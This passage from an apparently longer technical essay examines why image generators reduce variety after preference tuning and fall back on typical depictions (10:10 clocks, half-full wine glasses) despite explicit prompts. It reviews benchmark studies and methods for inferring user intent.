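One proposed explanation for narrowing is typicality bias, a tendency to rate familiar output higher even when it is no better. Skobelev and colleagues attribute this explanation to Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* is about language models. If the bias is in people's judgements, a reward model that learns those judgements perfectly will learn the bias too, so collecting more ratings of the same kind won't remove it.

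The effect on the optimum is easy to derive. Suppose the reward is the picture's real quality plus a bonus for familiarity, measured by the original model's own log probability:

r(x, c) = quality + α · log p(x | c)

Put this into the formula for q*, and the bonus becomes an extra power of p:

q*(x | c) ∝ p(x | c)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality/β)

Any positive α makes the power greater than 1. If α is twice β, the power is 3. With fillets and live fish of equal quality, a 60/40 split between them then becomes about 77/23, because 0.6³ is 0.216 and 0.4³ is 0.064. The chance that a user who asks for four pictures gets four fillets rises from 13% to 35%. This bias always favours the depiction that was already more common, whereas guidance can favour either one, depending on the background.

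The evidence for the bias concerns text. In Skobelev and colleagues' summary, raters tended to favour answers to which untuned language models assigned higher probability, even among answers matched for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes the bias as a preference for "typical" text. It is plausible that people also prefer familiar pictures, but that needs a separate test, such as asking raters to choose between equally good common and rare depictions of the same subject.

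The 77/23 result assumes that raters reward a familiar kind of picture. If the bonus depended instead on each picture's probability density, the result would also depend on how varied the pictures of each kind are. Suppose there are half as many possible fillet pictures as fish pictures, all equally likely within their kind. Each fillet picture is then three times as probable as each fish picture, and a power of 3 would give 93% fillets instead of 77%. Taken far enough, a bonus for density would favour blanks and blurs, which raters presumably don't. So familiarity to a person can't be quite the same as density in a diffusion model.

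Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of asking a language model for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A diffusion model can't write such a list, but a language model that expands its prompts could list several depictions of salmon and choose among them.

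### Variety before and after tuning

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly measured the loss of variety in pictures. They call it preference mode collapse, meaning a tuned model settles on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures.

Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety. The first set specifies portraits of people with different ages, ethnicities and features, and the second specifies 27 styles of painting. The third specifies two to five objects of a given kind, and the fourth specifies particular colours, contrast or brightness. Software then measures how similar the faces are, how much of the range of real paintings the styles cover, how much the positions of objects differ, and how widely the tones vary.

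The researchers tuned copies of FLUX.1-dev with several methods. The reward model was HPS-v2.1, a version of CLIP trained further on human choices. Their results are below, and the last row shows their own method, D²-Align.

| Model | Reward score | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
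| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the reward and reduced every kind of variety. The Flow-GRPO version of FLUX lost three-quarters of its style coverage and more than half of its tonal range. When 20 evaluators chose which of five models best showed the requested range of tones, they picked plain FLUX 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%.

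Most of these scores measure whether a model ignores details in the prompt, as when it draws the same face for "elderly South Asian woman" and "young Middle Eastern woman". The salmon problem is different because a prompt of only "salmon" has no such details. The layout score comes closest to measuring it, because it compares pictures from the same prompt. That score fell from 0.563 to 0.389 under Flow-GRPO, so a user who asks for four pictures has less varied layouts to choose from.

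The pictures also don't seem to be better overall, despite the high scores. On GenEval, both GRPO versions scored about 0.52, compared with 0.663 for plain FLUX, and a separate program for rating beauty also scored them lower. This looks like overfitting to one reward model, which is known to give higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures.

Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score HPS-v2.1 gave to an overly glossy picture, and they based their remedy on this. They learned a correction to the prompt's encoding, in the form of a list of numbers, instead of choosing such words by hand. They first kept the generator fixed and adjusted the numbers for 3,000 steps so that the modified encoding raised the scores of the generator's existing pictures. They then kept the correction fixed and tuned the generator on the corrected scores for 20 steps.

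The paper says the correction removes the reward model's bias, but some of the benefit may have a simpler explanation. A reward adjusted to suit the original model's pictures puts less pressure on the generator to produce different ones. Training length could matter too, since the GRPO versions were trained for 300 steps, although steps in different methods aren't directly comparable.

### Bleak requests and polished pictures

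A reward model can also work against a user's explicit request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), using prompts for pictures that most people would call ugly or gloomy. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions, adding to each a request for two to four usually unwanted qualities, such as blur, darkness or clashing colours. One prompt on their project page, *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, is for a picture of a lonely man at a table, pushed to the edge of the scene among melting cups.

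Ten generators each produced one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A large model that processes both images and text chose the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt, and its choices agreed well with those of human judges. The researchers then checked how often each scoring program gave the higher score to the picture the model had chosen.

| Scoring program | Agreement with the judge |
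|---|---|
| BLIP (not trained on preferences) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (not trained on preferences) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

All six reward models did worse than the two programs that only match pictures to text, so the prompts weren't simply too hard to interpret. But only HPSv3 did worse than chance. GPT-5, another independent judge, agreed with the first one on 85.3% of pairs, about as often as PickScore did. The paper's claim that reward models penalise such pictures is therefore too broad. It fits HPSv3 well, and HPSv2.1, which Chen and colleagues used for tuning, did not do much better than chance.

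HPSv3 had similar trouble with emotions. The researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

The conference poster by Guo and colleagues adds a smaller test on social criticism, including an anti-war scene and a child in a mask beside a polluted river. Two models related to FLUX generated images from the same prompts. DanceFlux, tuned with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, produced polished images, while Flux Krea kept the scenes bleak. HPSv3 scored the DanceFlux picture higher in all 20 pairs. The poster mentions six reward models but reports this count only for HPSv3, so the result doesn't show that all six agreed. It also refers to a set of 100 pairs without explaining how the 20 relate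 to it.

These preferences seem to carry over into generators. In the main experiment, about 64% of the time, the picture DanceFlux generated from a bleak prompt fitted that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. In a separate test, BLIP rated how clearly generated faces showed the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness but 0.27 for anger, while FLUX.1-dev scored about 0.50 for both. Guo and colleagues think FLUX.1-dev had probably already received some tuning for looks. If so, comparisons that start from it, including Chen and colleagues', miss part of the effect.

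Guo and colleagues object to the reward models' goal rather than to a technical fault, since the models do find pleasing pictures, as their makers say. They argue that a system may reasonably follow general taste by default but should drop it when the user explicitly asks for something else. They also worry about what they call reversed alignment, in which people who keep getting glossy pictures come to accept gloss as correct. Their experiments measure pictures and scores, so they don't show whether users' tastes change.

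### Tuning without the loss of variety

D²-Align is evidence that preference tuning need not narrow the output. It raised the reward from 0.310 to 0.343 and improved all four measures of variety, though some only slightly. SRPO also beat plain FLUX on three of the four, but its reward fell, so it is weaker evidence about the trade-off between reward and variety. However, the same team designed both D²-Align and the benchmark.

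The choice of reward also matters. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt to the reward, DanceGRPO's faces became more varied than plain FLUX's, and Flow-GRPO's were about as varied as FLUX's. Both still had less variety in style, layout and tone than before tuning. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Flux Krea followed bleak prompts better than any other FLUX version. Its makers had tuned it too, but they started from an earlier, less processed model and tuned it to their own taste instead of an average one. Google's Nano Banana could draw both polished and deliberately ugly pictures, but Google hasn't published enough about its training to explain why.

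Research on language models is also mixed. Skobelev and colleagues cite one study in which training on human feedback made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of answers to instructions. In another, some models lost most of their variety during ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference tuning.

In their own study, from September 2026, they tested whether fine-tuning on examples can restore variety. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If salmon pictures are split 60/40 between two depictions, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. For a 77/23 split, it is 65%. Dividing the model's figure by the figure for real people gives 1 when the model's answers are as varied as people's, and more than 1 when they are less varied.

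One study tested four small language models on questions from three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much more uniform than those of real respondents. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 real answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on only a little data could make answers more uniform, however. On one survey, the ratio for the model that started closest to the human level rose to 2.2 before falling. On programming problems, two models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and all four moved towards the human level.

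They also proved that the gap between the model's matching probability and the population's is at most the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions. So as likelihood training brings the model closer to its data, the model's variety must approach the data's. The proof isn't limited to text, but it covers training on examples of the wanted distribution. Preference tuning has a different optimum, and Skobelev and colleagues say its effects on variety persist no matter how many ratings developers collect.

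### The average rater and the person typing

Even a perfectly accurate reward model predicts what raters tend to like, which may not be what a particular user wants. In the earlier table, 55% of raters preferred fillets, and with β at 0.05 the tuned model drew them 99% of the time. If users were divided the same way, the 45% who wanted a live fish would get one about once in a hundred tries. The reward reflects the average preference and doesn't record which people preferred which depiction. Skobelev and colleagues cite work showing that combining raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others across all voters.

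The raters are also a selected group, and developers may discard their disagreements. Guo and colleagues note that 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40. To qualify, raters had to match professional artists' choices 80% of the time, and training used only comparisons with more than 95% confidence among raters. This filtering makes the ratings more consistent but removes the cases where tastes differ.

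Raters also have only the prompt to judge by. Someone asked to judge pictures for "salmon run" would probably choose leaping fish, and no number of ratings from strangers would reveal that favorite_Bonsai meant the game.

Another limitation of comparing pictures two at a time is that nobody rates the whole set. Four excellent photographs of the same leaping fish would each win their comparisons, but a user who doesn't yet know what they want might prefer a mix of a leaping fish, a swimming fish, a fillet and a scene from Splatoon.

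## What happens when the prompt asks for something unusual

If the prompt is "a clock", a picture of a clock showing ten past ten is a reasonable result, because the prompt left the time open and the model produced a common one. The same picture is wrong if the prompt is "a clock showing 2:35", because the model produced the common time despite a request for an unusual one.

Chollet's advice to write an unusual prompt for an unusual picture helps only with open prompts. "Salmon run" was open because it ruled out neither fish nor fillets. "Salmon in the river" does rule out fillets, so if the joke had happened as told, it would have been an override.

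An ideal model of the training data often draws the common depiction when the prompt leaves the details open. It is harder to explain why a model overrides an explicit request, but the data could cause some of these errors too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pictures of clocks at 10:10 outnumber those at 2:35 by 500 to 1, and that a caption containing "2:35" is 50 times as likely to accompany a clock showing 2:35 as one showing 10:10. By Bayes' rule, a clock with that caption is still ten times (500 ÷ 50) as likely to show 10:10 as 2:35. If people rarely caption clocks with the time they show, even a perfect model would usually override the request.

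In the simple account, guidance should counter the bias towards 10:10 by raising the caption's factor to the power γ. At γ = 7.5, even a factor of 3 becomes about 3,800, which would turn odds of 500 to 1 in favour of 10:10 into odds of more than 7 to 1 in favour of 2:35. So if a guided model draws 10:10 every time, either the requested time has almost no effect on its predictions or the simple account is badly wrong for that model.

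### A butterfly in a beehive

Researchers noticed early that image generators can override unusual prompts. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), which describes the generator Parti, lists "strong visual priors" among Parti's failures. A learned prior is an association that a model picked up from its training data and falls back on, such as polar bears with snow. One prompt Parti got wrong was for a glass without orange juice.

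Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, studied a less obvious kind of conflict, in which one thing in the prompt conflicts with something the model associates with another. They call this a contextual contradiction. For example, the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produced a butterfly on a flower, because the model associates butterflies with flowers, and a flower doesn't fit inside a hive.

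They looked for these associations in the cross-attention weights that link words to regions of the picture. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" had a high weight at the wolf's mouth, but also at a moon that the prompt didn't mention. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" had high weights around the hand, but the weight for "writing" was higher, and the model failed to replace the pen with a dart. These are single examples, and a high weight doesn't prove that the word caused the object. "Howling" might have had a high weight at the moon only because a moon had already begun to form there.

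A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the prompt partway through. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model's estimate of the finished picture contained a night sky and a moon from the first steps, and they remained even though the prompt said "midday". Huberman and colleagues started instead with a dog and a bird at midday before switching to the full prompt. The sky stayed bright, and the animals turned into a wolf and a bat. When they started with a rat instead of a bird, the early layout had nothing in the air, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

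This fits the earlier point that a diffusion model chooses between depictions while the picture is still very noisy. Layout and broad shapes form first. Later steps can change what an object is, but they can't move it or make room for it.

### Giving the model one prompt at a time

Huberman and colleagues turned this into a method that requires no retraining. Given the user's prompt and 20 worked examples, the language model GPT-4o looks for a conflict in the prompt, explains it briefly, and writes up to three prompts, specifying the image-generation steps at which to use each one. For "a camping tent is inside a bedroom", the first prompt can be "a pillow fort in a bedroom", which reserves space in the image for the tent.

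The researchers tested the method on three sets of prompts. Whoops! has 500 prompts that defy common sense, Whoops-Hard has 100 of the most difficult, and ContraBench has 40 prompts with contextual contradictions. GPT-4o rated how well each picture matched its prompt from 1 to 5, and they multiplied the ratings by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20.

| Method | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
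|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev with staged prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with R2F | 83.5 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with staged prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

R2F, an earlier method, also changes the prompt during sampling, but alternates between rare and common descriptions at fixed steps. It improved the scores by less than two points, so the choice of substitute and the timing seem to matter.

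GPT-4o both planned the prompts and graded the results, which could favour the method. But 61 study participants also chose the staged picture as the better match 81% of the time against plain FLUX and 70% against plain Stable Diffusion 3. The 18-point gain for FLUX on Whoops-Hard may still be inflated. If the researchers chose the hard prompts partly because FLUX had failed on them, some of those failures were bad luck, and even plain FLUX would have done better on a second attempt.

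Even with the improvement, FLUX averaged only about 3.1 out of 5 on the hard prompts. Huberman and colleagues attribute 63% of the remaining failures to a poor substitute, 33% to things the image model couldn't draw under any prompt, and 3% to bad timing. The method didn't help with a six-fingered glove or an upside-down bouquet in a vase. It also depends on the language model identifying which of the image model's associations conflict with the prompt.

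### Worlds with different laws

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on requests that break a law of nature. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food whenever the farmer appears, until the day the farmer kills it. The paper's benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios based on school physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology.

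Each scenario has three prompts. The first describes an ordinary scene. The second changes a physical law and states what the result looks like, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. For example, the second prompt might say that gravity pulls sideways and an apple flies off to the left of its tree, while the third would mention only the sideways gravity. The second prompt therefore tests whether a model can override the typical picture, because the model can pass it without working out any physics.

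Two models that can read images, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro, scored the pictures from 0 to 1. The score depended most on whether the picture showed the expected result. If a model's ordinary picture scored below 0.5, its other two pictures for that scenario counted as zero. Lei and colleagues tested ten open models and four closed ones. The table shows results for five of them, with Qwen's score first and Gemini's second.

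| Model | Ordinary scene | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.11 |

Nano Banana Pro was the strongest model with either judge, Qwen or Gemini. When the prompt stated the result, BAGEL was the weakest with Qwen as judge, and Janus-Pro-7B was the weakest with Gemini. All 14 models did worse when the law changed, even when the prompt spelled out the result.

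Two people checked the scores by rating 1,000 of the pictures without knowing which model had made them. Their agreement with each other was 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Qwen's agreement with them was 0.76 and Gemini's was 0.71. On the prompts that stated an unusual result, which matter most here, Gemini's agreement was only 0.58.

The drop between the first two columns is probably exaggerated, because the judges had different instructions for each column. For ordinary scenes, Qwen was allowed to give a high score despite minor flaws. For changed laws, it was told to act as an adversarial judge, look for flaws and score any ambiguity harshly. Lei and colleagues made these instructions stricter because Qwen had been giving high marks to ordinary-looking pictures. The correction may have been sensible, but it makes the two columns hard to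 compare. Differences between models within a column are more reliable, and the gap between closed and open models is large with both judges.

One comparison suggests that reasoning in text before drawing helps somewhat. On prompts that already stated the result, the version of BAGEL that does this scored 0.44 with Qwen, against 0.29 for the ordinary version. The benefit therefore can't come only from working out the physics. Perhaps the reasoning restates the unusual part in words the image component handles better.

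### Avoiding the usual names

If the word "butterfly" leads a model to add flowers, describing the insect without naming it might prevent that. Lei and colleagues tested this idea on the ten open models. In the prompts that stated a result, they replaced the names of the main objects or attributes with descriptive phrases and left the changed law as it was.

Every model's score rose, but by only 0.01 to 0.09. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, from 0.42 to 0.51. Five of the models gained 0.02 or less, about as much as their scores varied when the researchers changed only the random noise. Lei and colleagues conclude that names trigger learned priors, but that this isn't the main reason for the failures. That seems right, but the test gives only a lower limit on how much priors matter, because a description can carry the same associations as a name. For example, DALL-E 2 drew construction cranes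 when asked for a long-necked bird.

They also argue that diffusion models tie their associations to particular words, while models that handle text and pictures in one network tie them to concepts. The gains hardly support this. Show-o2, a single-network model, gained 0.06, and the diffusion models SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image gained 0.02 each.

Two further tests suggest that combining unlikely things is no longer the main difficulty. On 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together, the open models scored between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on common pairs. On simple symbolic scenes governed by a rule, no model scored above 0.61 even when the rule was normal, and changing the rule lowered most models' scores only a little further. Much of what looks like a strong prior in CF-World may therefore be a general weakness at following rules.

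*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast using human graders. It tested five open models on 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of difficulty. When the prompt put a person in an unlikely setting, such as someone working on a laptop in the jungle, the models succeeded 54% to 76% of the time. When it reversed a familiar relation, as in "a unicorn riding a man", they succeeded 0% to 6.67% of the time. A model can draw a unicorn, a man and riding, but nearly every picture of riding it has learned from puts the person on top. The jungle prompt changes only the setting, so the person and the laptop can keep their usual arrangement.

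### The full glass of wine

In the best-known informal test of whether a prompt can override the typical picture, people ask for a glass of wine filled to the brim. Photographs usually show a glass about half full. In *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users tried rewording the request and editing the picture but still couldn't get the wine to the top. *Expert comment*, from Liverpool Hope University in Britain, reports a half-filled glass "every single time" and attributes this to the statistics of the training pictures.

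OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator changed this in 2025. In a Hacker News discussion that includes jjbinx007, one user posted a GPT-4o picture that another called "an unexpectedly literal definition" of a full glass. Others wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on full glasses because it knew about the test. *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine* (2025), a reposted news piece, raises the same possibility. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this happened, and a famous test loses its value once developers might be preparing for it.

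The test also doesn't separate the two failures. "A full glass of wine" is an open prompt, because a restaurant would call a glass full even with plenty of room at the top. In *Follow Up*, a user describes getting such a glass from Google's Nano Banana 2. Only a prompt that mentions the brim tests whether the model overrides an explicit instruction, and many of the examples people share online don't show which failure occurred.

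Results on broader informal tests improved over the same period. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), from New York University, gave ChatGPT three tries at each picture and told it what was wrong after each failure. In November 2024, ChatGPT failed all three tries on 11 examples. By July 2025, it was "very substantially improved", but still not perfect. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet about five odd scenes, including a fox wearing lipstick and a llama with a bell on its tail. Google's Imagen 3 got three of the five right, and the blog's author declared the bet won after trying ChatGPT 4o in June 2025. These results all come from small sets of hand-picked prompts, some of which had been public for years.

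### Clocks that say ten past ten

Clocks make a better test because a clock's accuracy can be judged objectively and there are hundreds of times to ask for. Advertisers almost always set watches to 10:10. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues asked four older open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, for clocks at 48 different times. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position.

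The clock hands were off by about 90 degrees on average, as you would expect if the picture were unrelated to the requested time. Fractions of pizzas and pies went no better, with practically zero correlation between the fraction in the prompt and the fraction in the picture for all four models. The number in the prompt therefore seems to have had almost no effect, rather than being narrowly outweighed by a strong prior.

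The text encoder may lose some of that information. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, found that CLIP encodes descriptions of a shelf with "a few" books and one with "many" almost identically. Image generators of the time made an error on 80% of the pairs the researchers found this way, against 20.5% of comparison pairs.

Newer models do better, but by very different amounts. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 52 models on the commercial platform Magnific in October 2026. Each picture had to contain three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in different ways.

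| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | (no right answer) | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Positions of the hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same description plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

The scoring was fairly generous, since it accepted a minute hand up to five minutes off. With half that tolerance, and a stricter one for the hour hand, only 19% of the pictures from prompts that gave the time in digits were right. Two AI models read the dials without being shown the requested times and agreed on 96% of the dials. No person has checked a sample of the dials they agreed on, so shared mistakes could have gone unnoticed.

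Cazzaniga's results for individual models show that the two failures can occur separately. The table gives four examples, with results from Magnific first and from a second platform, Higgsfield, in brackets.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time is given | Pictures fully right with times in digits |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 (46 of 54) | 9 of 9 (18 of 18) |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 (8 of 54) | 9 of 9 (18 of 18) |
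| Flux.3 | 27 of 27 (53 of 54) | 0 of 9 (0 of 18) |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 (2 of 54) | 0 of 9 (0 of 18) |

When the prompt doesn't specify a time, Seedream 5 Pro nearly always draws 10:10, but it drew every requested time correctly. Chollet's advice therefore works for that model. Ideogram 4.5 rarely defaults to 10:10 but never got all three clocks right, so a strong prior for 10:10 can't be its main problem. When the prompt gave the times in digits, only 44% of the wrong clocks across the 20 models showed 10:10. The rest had other errors, such as swapped hands.

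Some models ignored the requested time entirely. MAI Image 2.5 and two versions of Flux.2 set every clock to 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, gave it in digits or described the position of the hands. In an earlier pilot, one model copied the requested times as text into little date windows on the dials but left the hands at 10:10.

### Do the fixes carry over?

Several models that had failed with words alone did better when a drawing was added to the prompt. MAI Image 2.5 went from none of nine pictures right to all nine, so it could evidently draw clock hands in other positions, at least with a pattern to copy. This helps anyone who needs a particular clock, but the user has to supply the unusual part of the picture. The drawing also made some of the dials look flat, as they did in the drawing. Even with the drawing, Krea 2 got no pictures right and Nano Banana Pro got one of nine.

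Güzelant and colleagues tried to fix the model instead. They replaced the written time with special tokens calculated from the angles of the hands, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 10,000 clocks. Accuracy rose from below 1% to between 63% and 78%, depending on which program read the clocks. More varied pictures alone were not enough. Training on the same pictures with the time in ordinary text left accuracy below 1%, even though 10:10 was rarer than average in that collection.

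During training, the researchers also gave the model the location of each hand in the picture. Without the locations, accuracy was only about 10%, even with the tokens.

The method worked about as well in visual styles absent from the training data. A version for fractions reached 89% on kinds of objects it hadn't seen, such as waffles and stained glass. But the clock and fraction versions each needed separate training on pictures with exact measurements, and neither would help with a prompt for a unicorn on a man's back.

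The GPT 2.5 models are the best candidates for a more general fix, because they got every clock right from text alone, whichever way the times were given. The three times Cazzaniga tested aren't special, so OpenAI can't have achieved this by adding a few pictures of one pose. It could still have trained the models on clocks in general, which had been a popular test for more than a year. CF-World covers far more kinds of request, but the newest OpenAI model it tested was GPT-Image-1.5, which scored about 0.7 when the prompt stated the unusual result. Running CF-World on the GPT 2.5 models would better show whether the improvement extends beyond clocks.

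## How systems try to recover what the user meant

Even a model that can draw a clock showing any time has to infer which time the user wants. Someone illustrating a bedtime story who types "a clock on a nursery wall" probably wants early evening, since ten past ten, the time image generators usually draw, is late for a toddler. But the prompt doesn't specify a time.

The system's task is then to estimate the user's intent and draw a picture that fits it:

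p(image | prompt, context) = sum over intents of p(image | intent) · p(intent | prompt, context)

The two factors can fail separately. The models that drew 10:10 despite an explicit request for 2:35 had a poor p(image | intent), while favorite_Bonsai's chatbot misjudged the intent. Context, which is whatever the system has besides the prompt, such as earlier messages, can change how it judges intent. A stranger who heard "salmon run" might put 95% on migrating fish and 5% on the game, and a friend who knew that the player loved Splatoon would reverse those numbers.

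Even with a good estimate of what users mean, a system that shows one picture will satisfy more of them by always choosing the most likely meaning than by choosing at random according to the estimate. Suppose that 60% of people who type just "salmon" want live fish and 40% want fillets. A system that randomly shows fish 60% of the time and fillets 40% of the time satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52% of users. Always showing fish satisfies 60%. If the system can show four pictures, it can show two of each, so that every user sees what they wanted.

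### How a human listener does it

People resolve ambiguous requests by asking questions, looking around, and using context and common sense, as Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) note in *Is the Elephant Flying?*. They also consider what the speaker could have said instead. Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation are to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. Someone who wanted fillets floating in a river would need to mention something so surprising, so a listener who hears only "salmon in the river" assumes they want live fish. The maxim about being informative also helps explain what people leave out of captions.

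In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed this reasoning mathematically in what became known as the rational speech acts model. In one example, a speaker must use a single word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue". The model assumes that speakers favour words that fit fewer objects. Someone who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square", which fit two objects each, so they say "blue" half the time. Someone who means the circle can say "circle", which fits only that object, so they say "blue" only a third of the time. If both blue objects were equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should assign a 60% probability to the blue square. When Frank and Goodman had people bet on which object the speaker meant, the bets closely matched the model's predictions.

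In later versions, the speaker also considers what the listener expects. Suppose nine in ten people who want a picture of salmon in a river want live fish, and the tenth wants fillets. Each can say "salmon in the river" or use a phrase that makes the meaning explicit. A listener who took the short phrase literally would guess fish 90% of the time, so it works 90% of the time for people who want fish and 10% of the time for people who want fillets, while an explicit phrase always works. If people choose phrases in proportion to how well they work, those who want fish use the short phrase 47% of the time (0.9 ÷ 1.9) and those who want fillets use it 9% of the time (0.1 ÷ 1.1). Multiplying by the 90/10 starting odds gives 0.43 for fish and 0.009 for fillets, so a listener who hears the short phrase should be 98% sure the speaker wants fish.

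An image model that fits its captions perfectly already does something similar, because its predictions reflect how people choose words for a picture, including writing "fillets" when the picture shows fillets. But its starting odds for each kind of picture come from the pictures people publish, not the ones they request, and are the same for every user.

### Rewriting the prompt and reasoning about it

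A language model that expands the prompt adds general knowledge of what usually goes with the words, but no information about the particular user. OpenAI found that GPT-4's expansions made DALL-E 3 more accurate, but it compared the pictures with the original prompt, not with what someone had in mind.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an unstated intent a language model can guess. A language model split people's long descriptions of photographs into details, hid between 1 and 15 details from each description, and turned the rest into a natural-sounding request. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, then wrote a full description from the request alone. On 78 test photographs, it recovered 14.8% of the hidden details.

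Many of those details were arbitrary facts about one photograph. Nobody could have guessed them and few users would insist on them, so the result probably understates how useful rewriting is to someone who would be happy with any sensible picture.

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic rewriting with a system that asks the user questions, using 29 professional design tasks and a language model playing the user. The table shows how closely the generated pictures resembled reference pictures (higher is closer).

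| Design task | Original prompt | Automatic rewriting | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 tasks | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.613 |
| Interior design | 0.362 | 0.619 | 0.671 |
| Logos | 0.396 | 0.567 | 0.631 |
| Business cards | 0.474 | 0.453 | 0.499 |

Wen and colleagues call the improvement from rewriting minimal, which is roughly right overall, but rewriting alone produced most of the gain for interiors and logos. Perhaps those tasks follow conventions that a language model can readily supply, while a good business card depends more on whose card it is. With only 29 tasks across nine categories, though, the differences between categories could be chance. The reference pictures came from FLUX.1, and the generator tested was a version of FLUX.1, so the scores partly measure how well each method reproduces that model's own style.

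A model that reasons before drawing also starts from the words alone. It can work out what they imply, such as that a nursery clock should show bedtime, and this reasoning improved BAGEL's pictures of worlds with altered physics. But Mehrabi and colleagues argue that common sense can't settle every prompt, because several readings may be equally sensible or the user may want a less sensible one. The common-sense reading of "an elephant and a bird flying" puts only the bird in the air, but a user illustrating a story about a flying elephant would want the elephant in the air too.

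### Asking the user

Clarifying questions can get information that no amount of rewriting or reasoning will supply, but they take the user's time. Pranav M R and colleagues define what a question is worth:

value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result without asking

With the 60/40 split among users who type "salmon", a system that picks the more common meaning succeeds 60% of the time, and asking first raises that to 100%. With a 95/5 split, asking adds only 5 percentage points, which may not justify the nuisance of answering. Asking about a detail the user doesn't care about has no benefit, however uncertain the system is.

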